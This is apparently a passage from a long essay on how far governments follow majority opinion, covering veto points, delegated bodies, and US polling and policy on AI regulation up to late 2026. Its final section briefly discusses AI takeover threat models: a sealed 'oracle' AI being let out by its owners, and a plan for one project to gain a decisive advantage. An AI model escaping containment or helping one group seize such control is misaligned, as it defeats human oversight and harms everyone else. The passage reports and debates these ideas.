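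Gilens and Page did not restrict their 2014 analysis in this way, but Enns finds that its results depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of how errors in measuring the groups' opinions are related. The opinions of middle-income and affluent people are so similar that these data cannot show which group politicians follow. When Enns treated the public as a single group, public opinion and interest groups' positions predicted policy to a similar extent.

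Enns gives good reasons to doubt that ordinary voters have no influence. But voters can have some influence and still lose often, and none of these criticisms changes the finding that an 80% majority got its way less than half the time.

### Following opinion without matching it

Policy can follow public opinion closely and still go against what the majority wants. Suppose that support for a measure in ten states runs from 52% to 88% in steps of four points, and that only the five states with more than 70% support adopt it. Policy is highly responsive, because states with more support are more likely to adopt the measure, but the majority loses in the other five states. Matsusaka (2025) tested whether responsiveness usually goes with majority rule, using 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that opponents later challenged in referendums. Legislators' responsiveness did not reliably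 predict how often they voted with the majority.

The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found the same combination in a 2012 study of 39 policies, including rules on abortion, health care and education. They estimated public opinion on each policy in every American state. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. In another paper on the same referendums, Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators matched majority opinion somewhat more often, voting with it 66% of the time.

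Lax and Phillips also found that states were more likely to match majority opinion on highly salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up covering seven health and immigration policies, found that majorities still often lost. However, states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion if the majority was large. A reformer with 55% support may therefore still gain by raising it to 75%, or by making supporters care more.

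### Where popular bills die

*Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) compared congressional decisions on 103 important issues between 2006 and 2022 with public opinion, using large surveys that described each proposal. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of the issues. About a third of the proposals had majority support but failed, and roughly a tenth passed without it.

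Most of the popular bills that failed had passed the House of Representatives. Of 69 popular bills that needed approval from both chambers, the House passed 87% and the Senate 54%. The Senate, where the threshold was 60 votes, never voted on 22 of the bills that the House passed. That threshold was a larger problem than small states having too many senators, another common explanation, which accounts for little of the difference because proposals that were popular nationally were usually popular in most states too.

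Each stage at which somebody can stop a bill is called a veto point. If a bill has to pass five of them and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

A bill's supporters have to win at every stage, so its opponents can stop it by winning once. A bill with an independent 80% chance at each of five stages has about a 33% chance of passing. If a well-organised group can reduce the chance at a single committee to 20%, the overall chance falls to about 8%. Gilens and Page found that interest groups put more of their effort into blocking proposals than into promoting them. Among the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a side, most of the groups involved were opposed in 55% of cases and in favour in 36%.

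A stalled bill can pass under a different voting rule even if public opinion hasn't changed. In the surveys, 89% of Americans wanted the government to be able to negotiate drug prices. The House passed a bill to allow this in 2019, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2022 Democrats put a narrower version into the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed the Senate by one vote under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority.

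Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws unless the issue seriously threatens its members' re-election. The essay is about regulating AI, but it relies on three older examples, which are of uneven quality:

- **Marijuana** is the best of the three. Majorities of Americans have wanted to legalise it since 2013, and Congress has not done so. In December 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up its move to a less restricted category of drugs, but that would not legalise recreational use. The majority has done better in the states. By then, 24 of them, with about half the country's population, had legalised it, many by popular vote.
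- **The embargo on Cuba** was still in force when the essay appeared. A 1996 law prevents a president from simply ending it, and Cuban Americans in Florida long defended it strongly. But Kuperman claims only that a plurality has opposed it since 1999, which need not be a majority.
- **Asbestos** kills thousands of Americans a year, but Kuperman admits that there is no polling on a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, and a federal court overturned most of that ban in 1991. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the last type still in use, although some factories have up to 12 years to comply. The main obstacle for decades was a court's reading of an old law.

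### Decisions taken without a majority

Congress also passes some laws that most people oppose. Of the 43 bills in the study that both chambers passed, eight lacked majority support, including a trade agreement and the 2008 bank rescue. These laws show that a government can adopt a policy without majority support, but the three-step argument also includes the claim that it cannot keep such a policy.

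**Britain's abolition of the death penalty** is a strong counterexample. Parliament ended hanging for murder in 1965, when polls found large majorities for keeping it. Sydney Silverman, a Labour MP, introduced the bill, and the parties let their members vote as they wished. The law was passed for a five-year trial, and both Houses made it permanent in December 1969. At the 1966 election, the uncle of a murdered child stood against Silverman as a supporter of hanging and won about 5,000 votes, but Silverman kept his seat.

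MPs kept rejecting attempts to restore hanging, including by 403 votes to 159 in 1994, although support for the death penalty did not fall below half in the British Social Attitudes survey until 2014. Abolition lasted for 50 years against majority opinion partly because no major party promised to reverse it, so voters who wanted hanging back would have had to abandon their usual party over this one issue. Abolition also left the typical voter no worse off. And once it was permanent, it was supporters of hanging who had to get a bill through Parliament.

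Central bank independence is an example of delegation. A government that sets interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election, because a cut creates jobs quickly and raises inflation later. In May 1997, five days after Labour won power, the British government announced that the Bank of England would set rates instead. The Conservatives opposed the change at first but accepted it in 2000.

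The arrangement survived a severe test after 2021, when inflation reached 11.1% and the Bank raised its rate from 0.1% to 5.25%. Someone with a £200,000 mortgage whose interest rate rose from 2% to 6% paid about £8,000 a year more. Surveys found more people dissatisfied than satisfied with the Bank. Voters removed the government in 2024, but the Bank kept its powers. The government still chooses the inflation target, and Parliament could take back control of interest rates with an ordinary law, so opponents have less reason to call the arrangement a dictatorship. Investors are also powerful defenders of the arrangement, because they would probably demand higher interest on government debt if politicians set rates.

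**Military base closures** in the United States show how delegation can overcome an organised minority. Members of Congress used to protect each other's bases, and the Pentagon closed almost no major ones in the decade after 1977. Congress then created an independent commission to choose which bases to close. From 1991, the president had to accept or reject the whole list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to stop them.

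If a list of closures affected 30 districts, the other 405 members of the House had nothing to lose by letting it pass, and it was too late to trade favours. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the final list. The five rounds between 1988 and 2005 covered more than 350 sites, and the closures lasted because reopening a base would cost money and need a new decision. But there was probably never a national majority against closing bases. Congress has also since refused to authorise another round, so the commission worked only as long as legislators were willing to use it.

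**The German Constitutional Court's climate ruling** of 2021 concerned a law that set emissions limits only up to 2030. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. Experts had estimated how much more carbon dioxide Germany could emit as its share of a global limit. The law would have let Germany use nearly all of that by 2030, leaving about two years' worth at the rate allowed in that year. The court held that this would force drastic restrictions on people's freedom later, and ordered parliament to plan further ahead.

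Parliament went beyond the order within three months. It raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65% and moved the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. The ruling came five months before an election, when the Greens were near the top of the polls, so the other parties had good reason to comply. It therefore seems to have pushed politicians in a direction many voters already favoured. A later government loosened the law in 2024 by removing binding annual targets for separate industries, but kept the overall targets.

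### Who speaks for future people?

Several countries have created bodies to represent future generations.

| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Demand information from ministries, comment on bills, and ask for time to prepare its comments, which could delay them | Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law |
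| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Investigate complaints, comment on bills, and challenge official decisions that threatened the environment | A 2011 law replaced the office with a deputy to the general ombudsman, who had weaker powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (created by a 2015 law) | Advise and review public bodies, which must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing | It has survived for more than a decade |

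The Israeli and Hungarian bodies could obstruct the government, and both lost their powers within five years. The Welsh commissioner mostly has to persuade. The first holder of the post criticised a £1.4 billion plan for a new motorway near Newport but could not have stopped it alone. The first minister cancelled the road in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment.

Three cases are too few to prove that weak bodies last longer, and a new government ended the Hungarian office while rewriting much of the constitution. Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, mentions two more cases, only one of which fits the pattern. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, with what Caney calls a quite limited remit. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, created in 2000, was also an advisory body, but it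 closed in 2011.

Investors and savers will complain if politicians interfere with a central bank, but the people who would benefit most from a body for future generations, such as a commissioner, cannot complain yet, and ministers may object when it delays their bills. Unless the body attracts supporters among people alive today, nobody with much power will defend it.

Caney's own proposals seem designed with this in mind. He wants reforms to be effective, to respect human rights and democracy, and to be capable of winning social support. He makes five main suggestions:

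1. An independent council of experts would forecast long-term problems.
2. Each government and opposition party would have to publish a manifesto explaining how it would deal with them.
3. Parliament would reserve certain days for debating the future.
4. A parliamentary committee would examine all government policies for their effects on the future and propose amendments.
5. Councils of citizens would discuss the future and feed their views into policy.

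None of these could overrule elected politicians, but they would force politicians to pay attention to the future, which is useful if the main obstacle is neglect. They might help pandemic preparedness, since most voters do not object to it, but they would do much less for a carbon tax that voters have considered and rejected.

Tyler John and William MacAskill, philosophers who want governments to give more weight to the long term, offer a partly similar list in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that includes government research bodies, assessments of how new laws would affect later generations, and citizens' assemblies on the future. But they also consider a legislative chamber devoted to future generations. If that chamber could block laws, it would be another veto point. It might stop reckless policies, but it could also stop a costly preventive measure that the other chamber had passed.

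### The democratic objection

Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions strong enough to do what longtermists want would no longer be democratic. They say these institutions would have to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, take their authority from expertise, resist pressure from voters, and put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive now when the two conflict. They are replying to the philosophers Schmidt and Barrett, who think democracies can reform themselves to serve the distant future.

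They then apply what they call the Substitution Test. They take four features of democracy and replace each in turn:

| What democracy has | What would replace it |
| --- | --- |
| Officials must regularly seek a new mandate | Permanent bodies with very long appointments |
| A later majority can undo a decision | Rules that need, say, a 90% vote to change |
| Officials answer to the people they govern | Officials claim to answer to people not yet born |
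| Citizens can keep redefining what future they want | Experts decide on the best path and fix it in place |

A country that made one of these changes might still be a democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari say that after all four, people could still vote but could no longer govern themselves. If changing a rule takes 90% of the votes, a little over 10% of legislators can block the change. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that survival might justify losing self-government, which brings them close to Porter and Gibbons, but they object to reformers promising both protection and democracy.

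The argument works against the extreme version. Its weakness is the claim that even moderate concern for the distant future requires all five features. A commenter on the essay objected that a policy that an ordinary majority could repeal would still do some good. Moderate protection can also achieve a lot. In the earlier example of a 7% risk of repeal at each election, a policy had about an even chance of surviving ten elections. A safeguard that halved the risk would raise the chance to

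0.965^10 ≈ 70%,

without making anything permanent. The commenter also thought that longtermists should want future people to be free to change course, because those people will probably know more about what helps.

None of Caney's proposals has the five features, and most existing independent bodies don't have them either. Gregory and Maheshwari recognise that democracies already have supreme courts and central banks, but argue that democratic choice would become impossible if such bodies covered everything that matters for the long term. This is a reasonable argument for limiting how much is delegated, but it gives little reason to reject a new body with a narrow task, especially if parliament sets its goal and can abolish it.

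### Consent, or only toleration

Insulating a policy from voters itself requires political support, and stronger protection usually requires wider support. In 2009, Germany adopted a constitutional limit on government borrowing, which required a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. An ordinary majority could not change the limit, because just over a third of the members of either chamber could block an amendment. But in March 2025, two-thirds of both chambers voted to loosen it.

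A policy can stay in place if voters merely tolerate it. For decades most British voters wanted to bring back hanging, but they did not make their MPs do it. Many borrowers disliked the Bank of England's decisions but did not demand that politicians set interest rates. So the first step of the three-step argument is false as it stands, because a democratic government can adopt some policies that most people oppose and keep them for a very long time.

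Some unpopular remedies may not survive in this way. Abolishing hanging required nothing of most people in their daily lives, and the base closures hurt a few districts once. Many long-run remedies impose costs on most households for years, and voters can choose a party that promises to end them, as Canadians could with the carbon charge. Germany's climate targets are easy to tolerate until they affect a household's choice of boiler. In 2023 the government proposed that newly installed heating systems should run on at least 65% renewable energy. After a public outcry it delayed and softened the rule, and the parties that took office in 2025 promised to abolish the law but kept the target of net zero by 2045.

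## What majorities want from AI policy and what has followed

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more restraint on AI than their government has imposed. Yet Congress had passed no law to regulate advanced AI by the end of October 2026 (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

Whether this counts as a large majority losing depends on what the majority has agreed to. Most polls measure only whether voters approve of a goal, such as keeping AI under human control. A voter can approve of that goal without accepting the trade-offs, which might be more expensive services, slower growth or losing ground to China. The same voter may also care too little about AI for it to ever affect their vote.

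### Slower, but not stopped

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. 76% of Democrats were worried about the pace, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

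People have little faith in the politicians who would have to act. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, but 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

In other polls, between half and two-thirds of respondents think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought so in February, with 16% unsure. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which only half did. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who favours AI regulation, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low figure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development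 but not stop it.

Fewer polls ask about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the groups that pay for them often have a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, ran its own survey. So did the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, ran the third survey in this table, which questioned 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026.

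| Who ran and reported the poll | What people had to judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, reported by Mousicos | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

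Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute had voters choose between three options, two at a time: no regulation, mandatory safety standards, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. This ban is very close to the pause in the first row.

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
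| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban has the support of 63% or 21%, depending on what it is up against. Mandatory standards beat both rivals, as the median voter theorem would lead one to expect of the middle option. If preferences are single-peaked, the 21% who like the ban best also prefer it to no regulation. That leaves about

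63 − 21 = 42%

who don't put the ban first but would still take it over no regulation. So if Congress cannot agree on standards, it will leave the country with the option that voters in this poll liked least.

The wording favoured standards, however. Voters read that standards would help prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The poll also used an online panel that people join by choice, and its results by age conflict with those of the AP-NORC poll. It found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so its result deserves more weight.

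The institute also calls party differences negligible, which is true of its questions about general principles. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The parties divide more over what the government has done. In June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought it had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the president is a Republican, answers to that question partly reflect views of him.

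### A choice of rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences over the design of AI rules outside the United States as well. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and published the results in July 2026. It was a conjoint experiment, like the Finnish and Italian ones on long-run policies. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

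- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, and purpose could not affect those choices. If x is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then

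(0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × x) = 56%,

which gives x ≈ 61%. That is a clear majority for safety, but a much narrower one than the American polls suggest. One reason is that people were weighing three features at once. Another is that Lundgren and Tallberg kept respondents who had failed an attention check, and anyone who picks at random pulls the result towards 50%.

The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. On average, people preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries that lead in AI. In China the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant.

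Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other people. If affluent people have more influence on policy, as Gilens and Page argued, this could explain only a little of the gap between opinion and law, because the same group was more in favour of having governments write the rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that America's approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans. But even the less popular features got average ratings above the scale's midpoint. Many people would apparently tolerate rules they would not have chosen, which is often enough for a policy to last.

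### What people would give up

A few pollsters have included a drawback or a competing goal in their questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that set delayed breakthroughs against mistakes. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) describes a survey of 1,001 registered voters, conducted on 12–15 December 2025, with a question that mentioned China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) set strict regulation against innovation. Gizmodo reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping workers and helping American companies win.

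| Poll | The cautious option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Build AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs: 77% | Build it quickly, even if that means mistakes: 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025, reported by Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Regulate AI strictly because of its risks: 59% | Regulate it minimally to promote innovation: 25% |
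| Blue Rose Research, reported by Gizmodo | Help workers who lose their jobs to AI: nearly 60% | Give companies incentives to outcompete the world, even if that costs jobs |

A majority of respondents favor caution on every one of these questions, including the one about China. That is better evidence than the approval figures alone, but the questions describe the downsides of caution vaguely. "Delayed breakthroughs" doesn't give respondents a loss they can picture. The phrase might sound different to someone waiting for a cancer drug. In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years and 16% a negative one, by far the best result of the seven areas it covered.

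Many voters may not believe that slowing AI would mean losing ground to China. In the same survey, only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on American competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one. The question is ambiguous, since someone could fear either that China will win or that the competition will become dangerous. But voters who don't expect AI to give the US an advantage over China would not expect to lose one by slowing it down.

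None of these questions included a sum of money. When pollsters included a monthly charge in questions about climate change, support fell as the charge rose. A similar poll on AI could ask whether people would still want mandatory safety checks if the checks added $10 a month to the price of an AI service, or if Americans got each new model six months after the Chinese did. Support would probably fall, but there is no good basis for guessing how far until somebody asks.

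People who live near data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, bear the noise and the demand for power and water, so they lose little by blocking one. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters would ban data centres locally if the alternative was to allow them with no special rules for AI, but only 38% would if the alternative came with rules. The rules covered matters such as security, transparency and retraining for workers, and would not reduce a data centre's noise, so some people seem to have used the question to express a view about AI in general.

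### Worried, but voting on something else

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, shows that AI can have low salience even among voters who think it likely to cause extinction. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

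These people may not quite mean what they say, since someone who really thought extinction likely would presumably rank it above the cost of living. Or they may think no politician can do anything about it. Either way, a candidate who campaigns on preventing extinction can't count on 27% of the vote.

Questions that mention AI give a very different impression. A May 2026 Fox News poll found that 40% of registered voters considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% considered it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Fox News Poll*). But respondents could call AI regulation urgent without ranking it above other issues. AI does badly when voters have to compare issues, and it came last of 13 in the September poll for Bores's organisation.

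Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly, while opinion on AI regulation has hardly changed. The Annenberg researchers interviewed mostly the same people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Over the same four months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

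A British experiment by the Social Change Lab suggests why. It had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing each harm made them to act. On a scale where environmental harm scored 100, human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Campaigners therefore face an awkward choice, because the harms that most motivate people call for different laws from the ones that might prevent a catastrophe. When a town blocks a data centre, for example, the data centre usually gets built in another town.

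### Is fear of losing control growing?

Polls conflict on how many people worry about losing control of AI. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that this concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. That is a surprisingly steep fall, and a difference in samples or questions could account for much of it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 84% of American voters agreed that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so that figure is probably too high. CBS News found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

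General hostility to AI is clearly rising:

- The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year, to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).
- In polls by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who think AI does more harm than good overall rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, Semafor reports.
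- Rutgers found that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Much of this concerns jobs, schools and daily life, so it could continue even if people stopped worrying about machines escaping control. To find out whether that worry is changing, pollsters would need to repeat one of the 2026 questions word for word in 2027. For now, any claim that it is growing or fading relies on comparisons between different questions.

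### What the US government did

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Most voters also opposed barring states from regulating AI, at least by the following year. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes its own rules, and 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

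The vote is weaker evidence of responsiveness to public opinion than it looks. Senators had been negotiating over a shorter ban until the night before, and when the deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate, voted to remove it. The majority also needed only to block a change, and the side opposing a change usually wins in Congress.

States remained free to regulate AI, and in September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. New York still adopted a law sponsored by Bores later that month. In the Fox News poll, which began the day after Trump signed the order, only 11% of voters thought the president should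 be the one to regulate AI, while 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states and 24% Congress. The president, the states and Congress together account for 61%, close to the 62% who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Most voters therefore want some part of government to be in charge, but they disagree about which.

In June 2026 another executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its two best models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described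 the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, which will make future polls about it harder to interpret. The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

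These measures move towards what the majority wants, but each uses the method that voters like less. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The difference will matter most when a check finds a problem shortly before a profitable release, because a company can leave a voluntary accord and a president can quickly reverse an executive order. But the June episode shows that a government can stop a model within days without asking Congress or the voters.

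### Money and AI in the midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and investors spent heavily. They spent mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president backed the largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, which favored light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

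*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Their largest bet of the general election then failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which has an interest in that reading, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

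White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. They spent $250 million, nearly three-quarters of it on competitive races. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the day after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on the ones they won. In a longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White adds that the super PACs were undefeated only in races they were always going to win.

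This does not show that voters punished these candidates for their views on AI. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost with or without the industry's money. A proper test would compare the candidates the industry backed with similar candidates in similar districts who got none of its money.

Political spending can gain influence even when it doesn't win elections. A donation to a legislator in a safe seat may not change the result, but it can still buy goodwill. Attacks can also frighten people they don't target. Bores, one of the industry's main targets, failed in his bid for Congress. Many things decide a race like that, but a state legislator thinking about sponsoring the next AI law will probably remember his loss.

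Data centres were the part of AI policy that reached voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to them helped shape several key races, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found in exit polls that big majorities of voters did not want one in their community. Exit polls of this kind measure approval, though, and someone can oppose a data centre but vote based on the economy. The new Congress therefore has a clearer message from voters about where data centres should be built than about how companies may use AI.

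### Why so little law has followed

The simplest explanation is that not enough time has passed. The Axios Harris poll, which already showed a large majority for caution, appeared in May 2025, about 18 months before the midterms. In the data that Gilens and Page used, the government made only about 43% of the changes that 80% of the public wanted, and it had four years to do so. If the chance of adoption is spread evenly over those years, the chance of getting such a change within 18 months is

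1 − 0.57^(1.5/4) ≈ 19%.

Even a very popular proposal would usually not have become law yet, so the lack of a federal law is normal for Congress and needs no special explanation. It may still be a serious failure, because AI can change more in 18 months than most policy problems do in a decade.

Low salience probably explains most of the rest. Data centres involve the same industry, president and rivalry with China, but voters care much more about them. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because a county council can refuse a building with one vote, while a federal AI law has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president.

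There is less evidence that lobbying determines AI policy than its reputation suggests. About 3,570 registered lobbyists work on federal AI policy, and Gilens and Page found that organised groups are good at blocking change. But the industry lost the Senate fight over state AI laws and most of the competitive elections it was involved in. It is also divided. Anthropic paid for the opposing campaign, and Fortune reports that leaders of several frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Lobbying may mainly affect the details of bills, and neither polls nor elections would show that.

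Executive power explains the form of American AI policy better than it explains the lack of a law. The president chose voluntary agreements and executive orders, and he could veto a stricter bill, but Congress hasn't sent him one. Trump cites rivalry with China as the reason for not slowing down. Voters reject that argument by about four to one, so if it is holding back a law, it must be because it persuades politicians.

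Europe's experience suggests that purely American causes can't fully explain why AI policy falls short of what majorities want. In Britain, 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, but the government's promised AI bill has stalled. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and has since delayed and trimmed some of the main provisions. Neither is led by Trump or has super PACs in its elections, although both have powerful technology lobbies and worry about falling behind.

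The explanations make different predictions, and some of them will soon be testable.

| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of time | Bills keep advancing at an ordinary pace and one passes by about 2029, without a crisis or a jump in public interest |
| Low salience | Legislators act soon after AI enters voters' top few issues, or act first in the states where voters care most |
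| Lobbying | Popular bills die in committee without a vote, and members with industry money oppose them more than similar members without it |
| Executive power | Congress passes binding rules and the president vetoes them, or a new president quickly changes course |
| Rivalry with China | Legislators who oppose binding rules drop their opposition once China accepts comparable limits |

The first test of what is blocking mandatory standards will come after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If their leaders hold a vote on the standards and Trump vetoes the bill, the obstacle is the presidency. If they never schedule the vote, it will be harder to blame him, and the remaining explanations will be lobbying and voters who care more about other issues.

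## Can AI risk be divided into technical and political problems?

Most American voters say they want binding safety standards for AI. Such standards would be useful only if somebody knew how to make the most advanced systems safe and could check that a company had done it. Much of making them safe is what researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People who think a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone or take control from humanity disagree about whether the world mainly lacks technical knowledge or political agreement.

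### Make it a mathematics problem

Ben Pace's *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018) argues for technical work to reduce existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. It is a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Pace argues that alignment is hard, and that whether developers get it right accounts for most of the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. He also argues that nobody will know when human-level AI is coming until it is less than about two years away. Because it could come soon, he thinks people should put extra effort into plans that would still work if it did.

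Pace concluded that people worried about AI should work on alignment, and should treat a problem as mathematical rather than political whenever they could. Weinberg had made a similar case for engineering in general. Pace's evidence, which he admitted wasn't strong, was that computer science, engineering and mathematics seem to progress faster than macroeconomics, political theory and international relations. He also wanted to keep governments from running AI projects, because an official who doesn't understand AI can't tell which experts do.

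Commenters found several weaknesses. One pointed out that the alternative to alignment research is activism or lobbying, so slow progress in political theory is irrelevant. Kaj Sotala, who had written a paper on how AI could cause catastrophes, objected that a safe design achieves nothing if people don't use it. His example was an "oracle", an AI that stays inside a sealed computer and only answers questions. Even if researchers learned to build one that never tried to get out, other owners would have reasons to let theirs out.

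Another commenter answered that serious researchers had never expected the seal to be enough. The commenter said they hoped one careful project would have the only oracle for a while and use it to gain a decisive advantage, but avoided saying so in public because it would sound like asking to run the universe. The commenter admitted that this claim about private opinions is hard to check. If it is true, the plan avoided the need for political agreement only by making one group powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

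### A ban without exceptions

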